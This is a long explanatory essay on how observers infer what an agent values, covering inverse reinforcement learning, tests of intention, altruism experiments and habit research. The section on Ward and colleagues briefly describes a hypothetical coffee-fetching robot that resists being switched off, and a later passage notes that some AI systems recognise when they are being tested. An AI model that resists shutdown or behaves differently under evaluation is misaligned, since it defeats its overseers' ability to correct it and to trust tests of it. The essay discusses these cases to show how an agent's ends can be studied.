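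Neither model tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of what actions lead to. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed that an observer whose values for these are nearly correct cannot count on getting even similar optimal policies, contrary to what Skalse and Abate had expected a year earlier. They measured error on a scale from 0, where two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where the orders are opposite. If the observer is wrong by any amount about the agent's discount factor or the effects of actions, the standard models cannot guarantee an error below 0.5, which they consider very large.

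The student's choice illustrates the problem with the discount factor. Suppose that studying itself has a reward of −89.5, the exam has a reward of 100 and her discount factor is 0.9. Choosing to study is then worth −89.5 + 90 = 0.5, so she slightly favours it over idling. Suppose also that she is Boltzmann-rational and that an observer can work out this 0.5 from how often she idles by mistake. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.91 will calculate that the exam contributes 91 and infer that studying itself has a reward of −90.5. A helper who uses this inferred reward with her real discount factor gets −90.5 + 90 = −0.5 and advises her to idle.

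With the original rewards of −1 and 10, the same mistake would make the reward for studying appear to be −1.1 instead of −1, and the advice would not change. The theorem is about what an observer can guarantee across all reward functions, so it doesn't imply that a small error usually does great harm. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible reward functions can help. For example, if the agent gets a reward from only one kind of event, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal. But an observer who assumes that passing is the student's only end has already assumed what the student values intrinsically, which is what the observer was trying to find out.

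Small errors about the behaviour can also matter. Skalse and Abate prove that under any model in which the policy changes smoothly with the reward function, two nearly identical policies can come from very different reward functions. For example, one student might study on 501 evenings in a thousand and another on 499. The first prefers studying and the second prefers idling, but a sample of their evenings will hardly distinguish them. Confusing the two may do little harm if the observer knows how random their choices are, because both are almost indifferent. But an observer who doesn't know this can't rule out that a nearly even split comes from a student who has a strong preference and chooses almost at random.

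Testing the model on more behaviour of the same kind may not expose the error. Suppose a student studies for 99 days and sits an exam on the hundredth. A model in which she simply enjoys studying predicts 99 days correctly. A model in which she studies for the exam, but which is slightly wrong about her planning, might get three days wrong and appear worse.

### Learning the planner

Since nobody can list all of a person's biases in advance, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data. Because of the impossibility theorem, they had to make some assumptions. They first assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks, but the negated pair also satisfies this assumption. So they also assumed either that the observer knows what the person wants in some of the tasks, or that the person plans close to optimally.

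For instance, an observer might watch the student catching trains, which she presumably wants to catch. If she regularly arrives just too late, the observer learns that she underestimates how long things take and can allow for this when interpreting her late start on revision. The inference from trains to revision is the weak point, because people probably have different biases in different tasks, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge.

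Shah and colleagues tested the idea on artificial agents that moved around small grids with good and bad squares. Some agents were overconfident about where a move would take them, some were too cautious, some looked only a few steps ahead and some discounted hyperbolically. In the version where the rewards were known for some tasks, the researchers first trained a neural network, whose structure suited planning, to reproduce an agent's policies in those tasks. They then kept this learned planner fixed and adjusted the rewards in the remaining tasks until its output matched what the agent did.

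Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the loss from this inaccuracy was much larger than the gain from learning the planner, even when the observer knew some of the rewards. Better networks might reduce the loss. Real people would be a harder test, because each artificial agent had one simple bias.

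*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts that many pairs of planner and reward function fit the same behaviour, and that simplicity is not enough to choose between them. It concludes that methods that use only behaviour inevitably rely on strong assumptions about how rewards lead to actions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) notes that even an observer who knew the planner exactly would face the ambiguity from reward shaping.

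### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

People seem to judge what others want without any of this machinery. A flatmate who finds the student asleep over her books doesn't conclude that she wanted to fail, and most other people would agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people make such judgements all the time and often reach the same ones. But their theorem applies to human observers too, so they infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable planning. They call these "normative assumptions" and argue that nobody could have derived them from observation alone.

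People's agreement on these assumptions doesn't show that the assumptions are correct, and people don't always agree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Miller, who found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite Slovic and Tversky, who found that people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. These disagreements concern difficult cases, and nobody seriously thinks the student hates everything she does. A flatmate deciding whether to wake her can probably rely on ordinary assumptions, but those assumptions are less secure for an agent very unlike the observer, such as an animal or a machine.

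The assumptions also have to be the right kind. Assuming that the student plans nearly optimally excludes her negative, who always chooses the worst plan, but it doesn't exclude the greedy pair. On that reading, every act she takes is worth 1 and every other act is worth 0, so she is perfectly rational and still treats each act as an end.

To exclude that reading, the observer has to assume something about her reward function, such as that her enjoyment of an evening's work doesn't depend on whether an exam is due. Under that assumption, enjoyment alone cannot explain why she stops when the college cancels the exam. The assumption is reasonable but may be false, since a student might enjoy practice papers only while they are useful preparation.

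Evidence from inside the agent may help where behaviour cannot show what the agent wants. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Her hand is so strong that she can lose only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, although he has been playing very confidently. She can call, which means matching his bet and comparing hands, or fold. Alice may want to win the money, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win. These are opposite aims here, but either can lead her to call. If she wants the money and judges by the cards, she calls because she expects to win. If she wants to flatter Bob and judges by his confidence, she calls because she expects to lose.

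Seeing how Alice reached her decision could settle the matter. She might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above one half, or estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it is below one half. In practice, an observer could also wait for a hand in which Alice knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people already rely on many normative assumptions when they interpret one another's behaviour.

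An observer who reads the procedure must still assume that a variable labelled as the chance of winning represents that chance. A person's brain has no labels, so the observer would first have to find out which activity represents the cards, Bob's confidence or the chance of winning.

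## Experiments that break the link between means and end

Assuming the student plans reasonably well, a direct way to learn why she studies is to ask what she would do if studying no longer helped her pass. This is a counterfactual choice, a choice an agent would make if its situation differed in a stated way. In a counterfactual test, an observer separates a supposed means from its supposed end and checks whether the agent still pursues the means. If the student still studies, passing is probably not her only reason.

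The early twentieth-century British philosopher G. E. Moore proposed a thought experiment of this kind for goodness. He held that a thing is intrinsically good if its existence would be good "even if it existed quite alone". As the course handout *Intrinsic value* (2026) words it, his isolation test asks what value a thing would have in complete isolation. Atheist Ethicist's blog post *British Ethical Theorists 0015* (2019) suggests that the test can help show what an agent values, even though the blogger believes that nothing has value in isolation because value always depends on desires.

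To apply it, the student would imagine an evening of studying that leads to nothing: no exam, no praise, no job, and no memory of the material the next day. If she would still choose that evening over an idle one, she values studying for its own sake. But she has to guess how she would feel in a situation she has never been in, and the test removes a great deal at once. Without his marriage, Rudolph's wedding ring would be a piece of metal, so by this test it would be worthless to him, although he doesn't want it for anything it brings about. An experiment can remove one consequence at a time and leave the rest of the student's life unchanged.

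### Three ways to break the link

The college can provide the end in another way, for example by announcing that everyone will pass. It can make the means useless by changing the syllabus so that the student's books no longer cover it. Or an observer can change only her belief about the means by telling her, falsely, that the syllabus has changed.

| Change | If she only wants to pass | If she only enjoys studying |
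|---|---|---|
| Everyone will pass | She stops studying and drops her other preparations | She carries on |
| Her books no longer cover the syllabus | She puts them away and looks for better ones | She carries on with the same books |
| She wrongly believes that the syllabus has changed | She puts them away and looks for better ones | She carries on with the same books |

All three changes make the student who only wants to pass put her books away, but what she does next depends on the change. Once she is sure of passing, she has no reason to go to revision classes either. When her books are out of date, she still wants to pass, so she looks for new ones. The search shows that she was studying to pass, because a student who studied only so that her parents would see her working would not need to replace the books.

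The false report is easier to interpret than the other two changes. Cancelling an exam or guaranteeing a pass may also empty the library, end the evenings with friends and improve everyone's mood, and any of these could change what the student does. The report changes only what she believes about her books, so if she puts them away, that belief explains why. Its drawback is that the observer has to deceive her.

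If the student has several motives, she may study less rather than stop when the college guarantees the pass. Suppose she cuts back from three hours a night to one. Her wish to pass then explains some of her studying, but it isn't necessarily two thirds of her motivation, because she may enjoy the first hour and find the third a chore.

### A definition of intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) uses this kind of test to define intention. An agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if some other action would become just as good for the agent once the same outcome was guaranteed under it. In the paper's example, Alice waters her plants. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so by this definition she waters them with the intention of making them grow.

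In the earlier example, the student gets −1 for studying and 10 for the exam, discounted by 0.9. Assuming the 10 is the value of passing, studying is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 in total. If the college guarantees her the pass, idling is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. This is more than 8, so by the definition she studied with the intention of passing. Another student gets 8 from studying itself and 1 from passing. Studying is worth 8 + 0.9 × 1 = 8.9 to her, and idling with a guaranteed pass is worth only 0.9. Idling is still worse than studying, so passing is not enough to explain why she studied.

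In the formal version, an agent follows a policy π and could have followed another policy π̂. Let U be its total utility, the sum of everything that counts for it, and let Y be a set of outcomes. The main condition is

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U, with Y fixed as it would be under π].

The left side is what the agent expects from its actual policy. The right side is what it would expect from the alternative policy if the alternative also produced the outcomes in Y. Ward and colleagues also require Y to be minimal, so that no smaller set of outcomes would satisfy the condition. Without this requirement, any side effect could be added to the set and count as intended.

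An agent intended an outcome if it would have acted differently had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. Suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. If he were certain to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If her car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy it. This test separates what Bob intended from what he merely expected, which a record of his actions and their results could not do.

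A harder case is an action with several reasons. In another of their examples, Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, wants her friends to think well of her and gets a tax deduction. Suppose each benefit is worth 2 to her and the gift costs her 3. Giving is worth 6 − 3 = 3. If she were guaranteed the deduction either way, keeping her money would be worth 2, so she would still give. An observer who tested only the deduction would wrongly conclude that it played no part. If any two of the benefits are guaranteed, keeping the money is worth 4 and she stops giving. Each benefit is part of a pair that, when guaranteed, stops her from giving, so she intends all three. She also receives the charity's newsletter, but she doesn't intend that, because guaranteeing it never changes whether she gives.

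The student could be in the same position. If she keeps studying after the college guarantees the pass, she may still have been studying partly in order to pass. To find out, an observer would have to guarantee combinations of outcomes, and the number of combinations grows quickly, reaching 1,023 for ten possible reasons.

### Finding the end of a chain

This definition doesn't separate means from ends. Ward and colleagues describe a coffee-fetching robot that acquires beans, operates an espresso machine and resists attempts to switch it off before it has finished. If any of these steps were certain to happen anyway, the robot could leave that step out of its plan, so under this definition it intends every step as well as the coffee. They designed the definition to cover instrumental goals. They prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome lies on a causal path from the agent's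 decision to its utility, and both means and ends lie on such paths.

An observer can still use the definition to look for the robot's end by guaranteeing later and later steps in its plan and watching what it keeps doing. If someone gives the robot beans, it stops looking for beans but still runs the coffee machine, so it wanted more than the beans. If someone else delivers the coffee, a robot that only wants the coffee delivered should lose interest in the beans, the machine and its own off switch. If it still resists being switched off, it has a reason to resist other than delivering the coffee.

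The student may be studying to pass, and may want to pass to get a degree that will get her a job. She stops studying when the college guarantees the pass, so studying was a means. An employer then offers her the job whatever happens in the exam. If she no longer cares about passing, passing was a means too. If she still wants to pass, passing may be an end, or it may lead to something nobody has guaranteed yet, such as her parents' praise. The observer can show that a step is a means by finding one later outcome that, once guaranteed, makes her lose interest in the step, but showing that it is an end would require ruling out every such outcome.

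### From behaviour to intention

An observer can't see whether an alternative is "just as good" for the agent. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural definition, on which an agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy when somebody guarantees that outcome. An observer can apply this definition without knowing the agent's rewards.

The two definitions provably agree under two conditions. The agent must be robustly optimal, meaning it adopts a policy with the highest expected utility after every possible change to its world. It must also choose its policy over the alternative only when that policy gives it strictly more utility. Without the second condition, the agent could keep its policy when the two were tied. If watering had no downside for Alice, for example, she could carry on even when the plants were certain to grow anyway, and an observer would see no change.

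Robust optimality is a strong assumption about the planner, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot justify assumptions of this kind. A second student with the opposite rewards, who always picks the worst plan by those rewards, would behave just like the first. She would also stop studying if the college guaranteed her a pass, so we would wrongly conclude from the test that she wanted to pass.

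The negative student is an unlikely case, but milder failures are common. A student who hasn't heard the college's announcement will carry on studying for an exam she has already passed. Ward and colleagues point out that intention depends on what the agent believes about the world. In their example from philosophy, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He becomes so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who happens to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to cause it in this way. An observer whose model correctly treated the pedestrian and the uncle as one person would wrongly conclude that he did.

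### A game-playing agent and a language model

Ward and colleagues first apply the behavioural definition to results from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent avoids obstacles and enemies to collect a coin. In the standard levels, the coin is always at the right-hand end. When di Langosco and colleagues put it directly in front of an agent trained on these levels, the agent ignored it and carried on to the end. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, did not head for the end of the level when the coin was in front of it. Ward and colleagues conclude that the second agent intended to get the coin and the first did not.

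The conclusion about the first agent is a little too strong by their own definition. They accept that checking every combination of outcomes is infeasible and that the result shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason for going to the end of the level. The result also doesn't show whether the agent was trying to reach the end or to move right, because both goals produce the same behaviour in these levels wherever the coin is placed.

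Ward and colleagues then tested GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. A user wrote that he might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call emergency services and not to treat himself. When the message also mentioned that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to get medical help. But medical help may have been a means to the user's survival, and this pair of messages can't show whether it was.

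In a second demonstration, GPT-4 was told to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit when the user asked about breakfast, and stopped when the user mentioned a banana. When the user mentioned an apple instead, it kept hinting. GPT-4 was then told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It steered the user towards "monkey" and, once the user had said it, dropped that step and moved on to "banana", as the coffee robot should drop its completed steps. But the instructions had specified which word was the means and which was the end, so the test confirmed an answer that was already known.

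The result of a third demonstration is harder to interpret. GPT-4 agreed to translate French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Read literally, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it refused once he said he knew how. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, much as Louis didn't recognise his uncle. Or it may have known, but the mention of C-4 led it to give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful. Teaching the user was unintended on the first explanation, but may have been intentional on the second.

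The added sentence guaranteed the outcome but also drew attention to the explosive. An observer could separate these effects by instead adding a sentence that names C-4 without claiming any knowledge of it. If GPT-4 still refused, its refusal would not depend on the guarantee. More generally, a change meant to fix one outcome should be compared with one that leaves that outcome open but is otherwise the same. These were single conversations, so they show how to apply the definition but not how often GPT-4 behaves in these ways. Small differences in wording can also alter a model's answers, and some systems recognise that they are being tested.

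### Do people help for the other person's sake?

Psychologists have used the same logic for more than forty years in experiments on why people help each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism* retells a story in which Thomas Hobbes gave alms to a beggar and, when asked why, said that the gift relieved both the beggar's distress and his own distress at seeing it. Egoists hold that people want only their own good for its own sake and help others as a means to it, while defenders of altruism hold that people sometimes want another person's welfare for its own sake.

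Daniel Batson, a social psychologist, has led the largest programme of experiments on this question. He uses "empathy" for feelings such as sympathy, compassion and tenderness towards someone in need, and "personal distress" for feelings such as alarm and upset. He hypothesises that empathy makes people want the other person's welfare for its own sake. Many studies have found that people who feel more empathy help more, but egoists can explain this too. According to In-Mind's *Altruism*, a helper may want to end an unpleasant feeling, avoid punishment or gain a reward. Defenders of altruism accept that helping often brings these benefits, but regard them as side effects. The experiments therefore vary whether helping is the best way to reach the altruistic goal or an egoistic one.

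The best-known experiment, which Batson and four colleagues published in 1981, tested whether people help others in order to end their own discomfort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes the procedure. Students watched a recording that they believed was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks at random intervals while she worked on a task. Elaine, who was working for the researchers, appeared to be suffering and said that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks. The experimenter then asked each student whether she would take Elaine's place.

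The researchers gave each student a questionnaire on values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled in. To try to produce more empathy in some students, they made Elaine's answers closely match those the student had given weeks before. The other students saw answers very different from their own. The researchers also told some students that they could leave if they refused to take Elaine's place, and told the rest that if they refused, they would have to watch eight more trials.

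Leaving is another route to the egoistic end. A student who wants only to stop feeling bad can get what she wants by walking away, so she should help less often when leaving is easy. A student who wants Elaine to stop suffering can't achieve that by leaving, so she should help in both cases. These were the percentages of students who agreed to take the shocks:

| | Free to leave | Had to keep watching |
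|---|---|---|
| Less empathy | 18% | 64% |
| More empathy | 91% | 82% |

Most students in the low-empathy group helped only when they would otherwise have had to keep watching. In the high-empathy group, the freedom to leave made no clear difference. Batson's hypothesis predicts this pattern. Each group had only 11 students, so one student's answer changes a percentage by nine points. But Batson and his colleagues tested this explanation in six experiments, with two ways of making escape easy and two kinds of need, and most showed the same pattern.

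The exception was an experiment in which the experimenters told students that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful". Even students who reported a good deal of empathy tended to help only when they couldn't easily leave. Batson, who had expected this result, thinks they still wanted to help the other person for her own sake but wanted to avoid severe pain more. This explanation is reasonable. If he is right, an agent can have an intrinsic desire and still fail a test of this kind because another desire is stronger. Similarly, making studying painful enough could stop a student who loved it.

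A more serious objection is that leaving the room may not end the discomfort. Someone who walks out on a person they care about may expect to keep thinking about that person. If the students with more empathy expected this, only helping would relieve their discomfort, and egoists would also predict that they would help whether or not they could leave. Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by varying how easily people thought they could escape the memory as well as the scene. People who felt more empathy still helped more than those who felt less, even when they thought the memory would be easy to escape. One of the two experiments also suggested that wanting to escape such thoughts may be a separate motive for helping, so the finding doesn't rule out that motive.

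### Approval, guilt and mood

People may also help because others would think badly of them if they refused. In 1986, Fultz, Batson and colleagues tested this by asking students to read notes from Janet, a lonely first-year student who wanted a friend. They asked some students to imagine how Janet felt and others to stay objective. The students then had an unexpected chance to volunteer to spend time with her.

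Half of the students believed refusing would be private. They received the notes in a sealed envelope, thought nobody else would read them and returned their answers in another sealed envelope. The researchers also told them that Janet would never know anyone had asked them. The other students knew that both the experimenter and Janet would learn of a refusal. If empathy leads to helping only through fear of disapproval, it should have increased helping only in this second group. But students with more empathy offered more time in both groups.

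People can feel guilty about refusing to help even when nobody else will know. If they help to avoid that guilt, a good excuse for refusing should reduce helping. In 1988, Batson and colleagues tested this by telling some people that most of those asked before them had declined to help. This excuse reduced helping among people who felt little empathy, but had much less effect on those who felt more empathy.

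Experiments on mood suggest that sad people help others as a means of feeling better. Researchers put people in a sad or happy mood, gave them a placebo and told half of them that it would keep their mood fixed for a while. Sad people helped more than usual only if they thought their mood could change, while happy people helped more in either case. Since the placebo did nothing, the researchers had changed only what people believed helping could achieve, and this was enough to remove the effect of sadness.

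The social psychologist Robert Cialdini argued that empathy might lead people to help because seeing someone suffer makes them sad and helping improves their mood. In 1987, he and his colleagues reported that empathy no longer increased helping when people believed a drug had temporarily stopped their mood from changing. In 1989, Batson and colleagues instead led people to expect an experience that would improve their mood whether or not they helped, and those who felt more empathy still helped. The two results support different conclusions, perhaps partly because being told about a drug's effects could also distract people from the person in need.

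People might also help others for the pleasure of seeing them recover. Batson and colleagues tested this in three experiments reported in *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991). In one, they told some people that they would hear how the woman they helped was getting on, and told others that they would not. In the other two, people could choose to hear an update on someone in need after learning that the chance of improvement was 20%, 50% or 80%. If people help for this pleasure, they should help more when they will hear the outcome, and should be more eager for news when it is likely to be good. None of the experiments produced this pattern. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, described the results up to then as impressive support for altruism.

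### Oneness and other challenges

Cialdini and colleagues proposed a different rival explanation in 1997, that people help those close to them because they feel a kind of oneness with them. If the helper no longer distinguishes herself from the other person, it no longer makes sense to ask whether she acts for herself or for someone else. They measured oneness by asking people to choose from pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees, and to say how far they would use "we" for themselves and the other person. In three studies, they found that oneness explained helping and that empathy, though present, played no causal role.

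Batson and colleagues replied in the same year that these studies had methodological problems. In two experiments designed to avoid them, empathy clearly contributed to helping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a conceptual objection. A woman of 30 who saves for her old age is acting for herself, because she will be the same person at 70. But someone who picks two overlapping circles to describe a friendship isn't claiming to be the same person as her friend. The measures may show closeness or similarity, and people can want the good of someone close to them for that person's sake. Even if oneness causes helping, that wouldn't make the helping egoistic.

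Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson concluded in *Unto Others* (1998) that the experiments had not ruled out every egoistic explanation. They thought evolutionary theory offered a better argument. A parent who cares about its child's welfare for the child's own sake will probably look after the child more reliably than one who helps only to relieve its own distress, because the second parent's help depends on feeling distress at the right times. Stich, Doris and Roedder, in *Altruism* (2010), found neither side's evolutionary arguments convincing and were much more hopeful about the psychological experiments. According to the encyclopedia, to which Stich and Doris also contributed, Batson's findings make altruism a serious contender but are not conclusive.

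Another concern is that the experiments were small, and many psychological findings from small samples have failed to replicate. McAuliffe and colleagues (2018) ran a preregistered online study with 680 people and found clear support for the link between empathy and helping. However, they did not repeat the escape experiment, so their result does not settle what motivates the helping.

The same study raised a doubt about using instructions to produce empathy. Asking people to imagine another person's feelings seems to do little to increase it, while asking them to stay objective reduces it. The high-empathy students in the Janet study may therefore have felt what most people would feel, and the others may have been unusually detached. This doesn't undermine the comparison between public and private refusals, but it means the high-empathy group may be the one that resembles ordinary helpers.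 The 1981 experiment used similarity instead of these instructions, so the doubt doesn't apply to it directly.

### Ends that nobody tested

Batson argues by elimination. Since no known egoistic explanation, or combination of them, seems to account for all the results, he tentatively accepts that empathy produces altruism. But each experiment can exclude only the ends its designers thought of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that sealed envelopes can't hide a refusal from God. Many people believe a god knows what they do and may punish them. If they also think punishment is more likely when they refuse someone they feel for, fear of it would lead them to help Janet in private as well as in public, and to take Elaine's place when they were free to leave.

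Other possible ends are neither selfish nor altruistic. A person may want to be fair for its own sake, or to follow a rule of her culture about helping people in trouble. Batson recognises motives based on moral principles and says there is little evidence for or against them. People follow many other rules, and according to the encyclopedia nobody has begun to exclude these. A wish to follow such a rule for its own sake would refute egoism too, so the gap matters mainly to someone who wants to know what the helper values. Similarly, a student who keeps studying after the college guarantees her a pass may enjoy the work, want to keep a promise or believe that students ought to study.

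Researchers can shorten the list by choosing subjects who are unlikely to have some of these ends. Warneken and Tomasello found that children of 18 months will cross a room to pick up a clothes peg that an adult has dropped, even if they have to leave a new toy. They do this without a reward and when their parents are absent. Children seem to start managing their reputations in sophisticated ways only later, so these children are less likely to be helping in order to look good. But the encyclopedia notes that they may still want approval, or adults may have rewarded them for helping in the past.

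All of these tests also depend on what the subjects believe. The students had to believe that they could really leave, that the envelopes would keep their answers secret and that a drug could fix their mood in place. If they didn't, the link was not broken, which tends to make an instrumental motive look intrinsic. Someone who helps only to avoid disapproval but doesn't trust the envelope will help in the private condition too, and will look like an altruist. A student who doesn't trust the college's announcement will keep studying and look as if she enjoys it.

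In the 1981 experiment, the students with less empathy helped much less when they were free to leave. They evidently believed that leaving would bring them relief, which is some evidence that the instructions were convincing. This can't show that students with more empathy expected the same relief, so the later work on memory was necessary. An observer can check the student's belief similarly, by looking at other things she would do only for the exam. If she cancels her extra tutoring and stops asking about past papers but still opens her books every night, she probably believes the announcement, and passing no longer explains her studying.

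Even then, she may be studying out of habit, not for the sake of anything. According to the encyclopedia, Gęsiarz and Crockett (2015) argue that some helping comes from a habitual system that repeats what has brought rewards in the past, whether or not it still does. Someone helping out of habit could help Elaine whether or not they were free to leave, without wanting either Elaine's relief or their own.

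## Behaviour that continues after its payoff is gone

Suppose the college cancels the exam, the student knows it, and she still opens her books after dinner. Psychologists who study learning in animals would suspect a habit, because they identify habits by whether an animal keeps working for an outcome it no longer wants. Those who study motivation would instead suspect that she likes the work, because they usually measure interest by how long people carry on without a reward.

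### Making the food worthless

Researchers who study animal learning use a procedure called outcome devaluation. They first train a hungry rat to press a lever for food pellets. Then, usually in the rat's home cage, they make the pellets worthless to it, either by letting it eat its fill or by giving it a drug that causes nausea after it has eaten some. Finally, they return the rat to the lever and count its presses without delivering any food.

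Keeping these steps apart means the rat never presses the lever and then receives a pellet that disgusts it, so it can't have learned that pressing turns out badly. If it presses less in the test, it must be combining two facts it learned on different occasions: that the lever produces pellets and that it no longer wants them. If pellets were delivered during the test, the rat could learn from them directly, and a drop in pressing would no longer show that it had combined the two facts.

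Adams and Dickinson (*Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, 1981) gave hungry rats one food for pressing a lever and another food regardless of what the rats did. They then used illness to make some rats averse to the food they had worked for and others averse to the free food. The first group pressed less than the second. Since both groups had been ill, illness alone can't explain the difference.

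A year later, Adams found that this effect disappeared in rats with much more training. They kept pressing the lever even though they no longer wanted the food. The usual explanation is that repetition strengthens a direct link between seeing the lever and pressing it, until the sight alone triggers the pressing.

The kind of training matters too. Rats form habits more readily when a pellet becomes available after a certain time than when it follows a certain number of presses. In the timed case, pressing faster earns little extra. Rats that can choose between two responses while they learn may keep taking the outcome into account even after long training. A student who does the same thing every night, with little visible effect on her marks, therefore seems more likely to be acting from habit than one who decides each evening what to work on.

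An agent can also persist because it hasn't yet learned that an outcome has lost its value. According to Dickinson and Balleine, animals learn what a food or drink is worth to them largely by consuming it. In one experiment, rats learned two actions that led to different outcomes. When the researchers later made the rats thirstier, they favoured the action whose outcome they had already tasted when very thirsty. Similarly, a student may keep working for prizes because she hasn't won one since they stopped pleasing her. Her behaviour would look like a habit, although she is still pursuing a goal.

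### Stored values that are out of date

An agent may also persist because it acts on a stored estimate of how well an act has turned out in the past, without working out the consequences afresh. A standard rule for learning such estimates is

Q(study) ← Q(study) + α[r + γV(prepared) − Q(study)].

Here Q(study) is the stored value of studying, r is the immediate reward and V(prepared) is the stored value of being prepared. The discount factor γ is 0.9, as before. The term in brackets is the gap between how the evening turned out and what the agent expected, and the learning rate α sets how much of that gap the agent corrects each time.

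Suppose the student has a test every morning, with the same rewards as in the earlier example: −1 for studying, 0 for idling and 10 for the test. After many evenings, the stored value of being prepared is 10 and that of studying is 8. The college then abolishes the tests. A student who plans ahead stops at once. A student who relies on stored values changes them only through experience, even if she has heard the announcement. Each morning without a test moves V(prepared) towards 0, and each evening of studying moves Q(study) towards −1 + 0.9 × V(prepared). With a learning rate of one half, the values at the start of each evening are these:

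| Evening | Being prepared | Studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 5.75 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 1.81 |
| 6 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 7 | 0.16 | −0.02 |

The student studies for six evenings and idles on the seventh. On the second evening, studying is still worth 8 to her because the morning without a test lowered only the value of being prepared. The value of studying falls in turn when she next studies.

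For those six evenings, she acts like a student who gets 8 from studying itself. An observer who watched only the first week after the announcement could easily mistake a means for an end. Watching for longer would reveal the difference, because a student who enjoys studying receives a new reward every evening, which keeps the stored value of studying from falling. But with a low learning rate, the first student's stored value could take months to correct, and if something kept her from studying during that time, it would not change until she studied again.

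Researchers call this kind of learning "model-free" because it uses no model of what leads to what, and many have regarded it as the basis of habit. The evidence for this in people is weak. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) cites two studies in which model-free learning was unrelated to how people behaved after devaluation. An exploratory analysis in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* even linked it with goal-directed behaviour. The update rule therefore shows one way an agent can keep pursuing a means after its purpose is gone, but human habits may work differently.

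### Five attempts to create habits in people

If repetition turns actions into habits, researchers should be able to produce a habit by giving people enough practice. Tricomi and colleagues reported doing so in 2009. They had 31 people press keys for snacks, then eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. People who had trained for three days kept pressing for that snack more than people who had trained for one.

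De Wit and colleagues tried to produce the same effect in five experiments, the last two of which closely followed Tricomi's procedure.

| Task | People | Less practice | More practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid electric shocks | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Avoid loud noises | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Earn coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
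| Earn snacks (New York) | 64 | about 1,900 presses | about 8,600 presses |
| Earn snacks (Amsterdam) | 51 | about 2,100 presses | about 11,400 presses |

In the shock experiment, signals on a screen warned people of a shock to the left or right wrist, which they could prevent by pressing a pedal. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told people they would get no more shocks there. People's response rate to signals for that wrist fell by 74 percentage points, compared with 2 points for the other wrist. The group with more practice did not show the loss of flexibility that the researchers had predicted.

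The other experiments also produced no convincing evidence that more practice made people less flexible. In the noise experiment, the result was close to statistically significant, but the people with the most practice adjusted at least as well as those with less. In each of the last three experiments, the data were about four times as likely if extra practice made no difference as if it did.

Longer practice might still have produced habits. One diary study found that people took an average of 66 days to form a habit, with a range from 18 to 254, while these experiments lasted three days at most. People may also have formed habits but overridden them, because they were paying attention in a laboratory and had just heard that the outcome was worthless. Tricomi's participants did the task inside a noisy brain scanner, which may have made overriding a habit harder.

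Later researchers have had more success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that longer training on a game-like phone app made people less sensitive to devaluation, although the most engaged users, who practised more, were more likely to remain flexible. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* describes a task that produces inflexible responses within about an hour. But the researchers excluded about half of the participants in one version and about 30% in another, and they have not yet compared the results with habits in daily life.

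Several studies have found that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder keep responding for devalued outcomes more than other people do. De Wit and colleagues suggest that this may reflect weaker control over their actions rather than stronger habits. The devaluation test alone cannot distinguish the two, because either would make someone keep responding. If the student is exhausted and distracted when she keeps studying after the cancellation, her habit may be no stronger than anyone else's, and she may be worse at interrupting it.

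### Puzzles in an unwatched room

In the other tradition, continuing without a payoff is a sign that a person is interested in the activity itself. The social psychologist Edward Deci introduced the standard measure in *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* (1971). He considered people intrinsically motivated when they receive "no apparent rewards except the activity itself". He measured this by recording how long they continued an activity when they were alone, believed nobody was watching, had other things to do and had nothing to gain by continuing.

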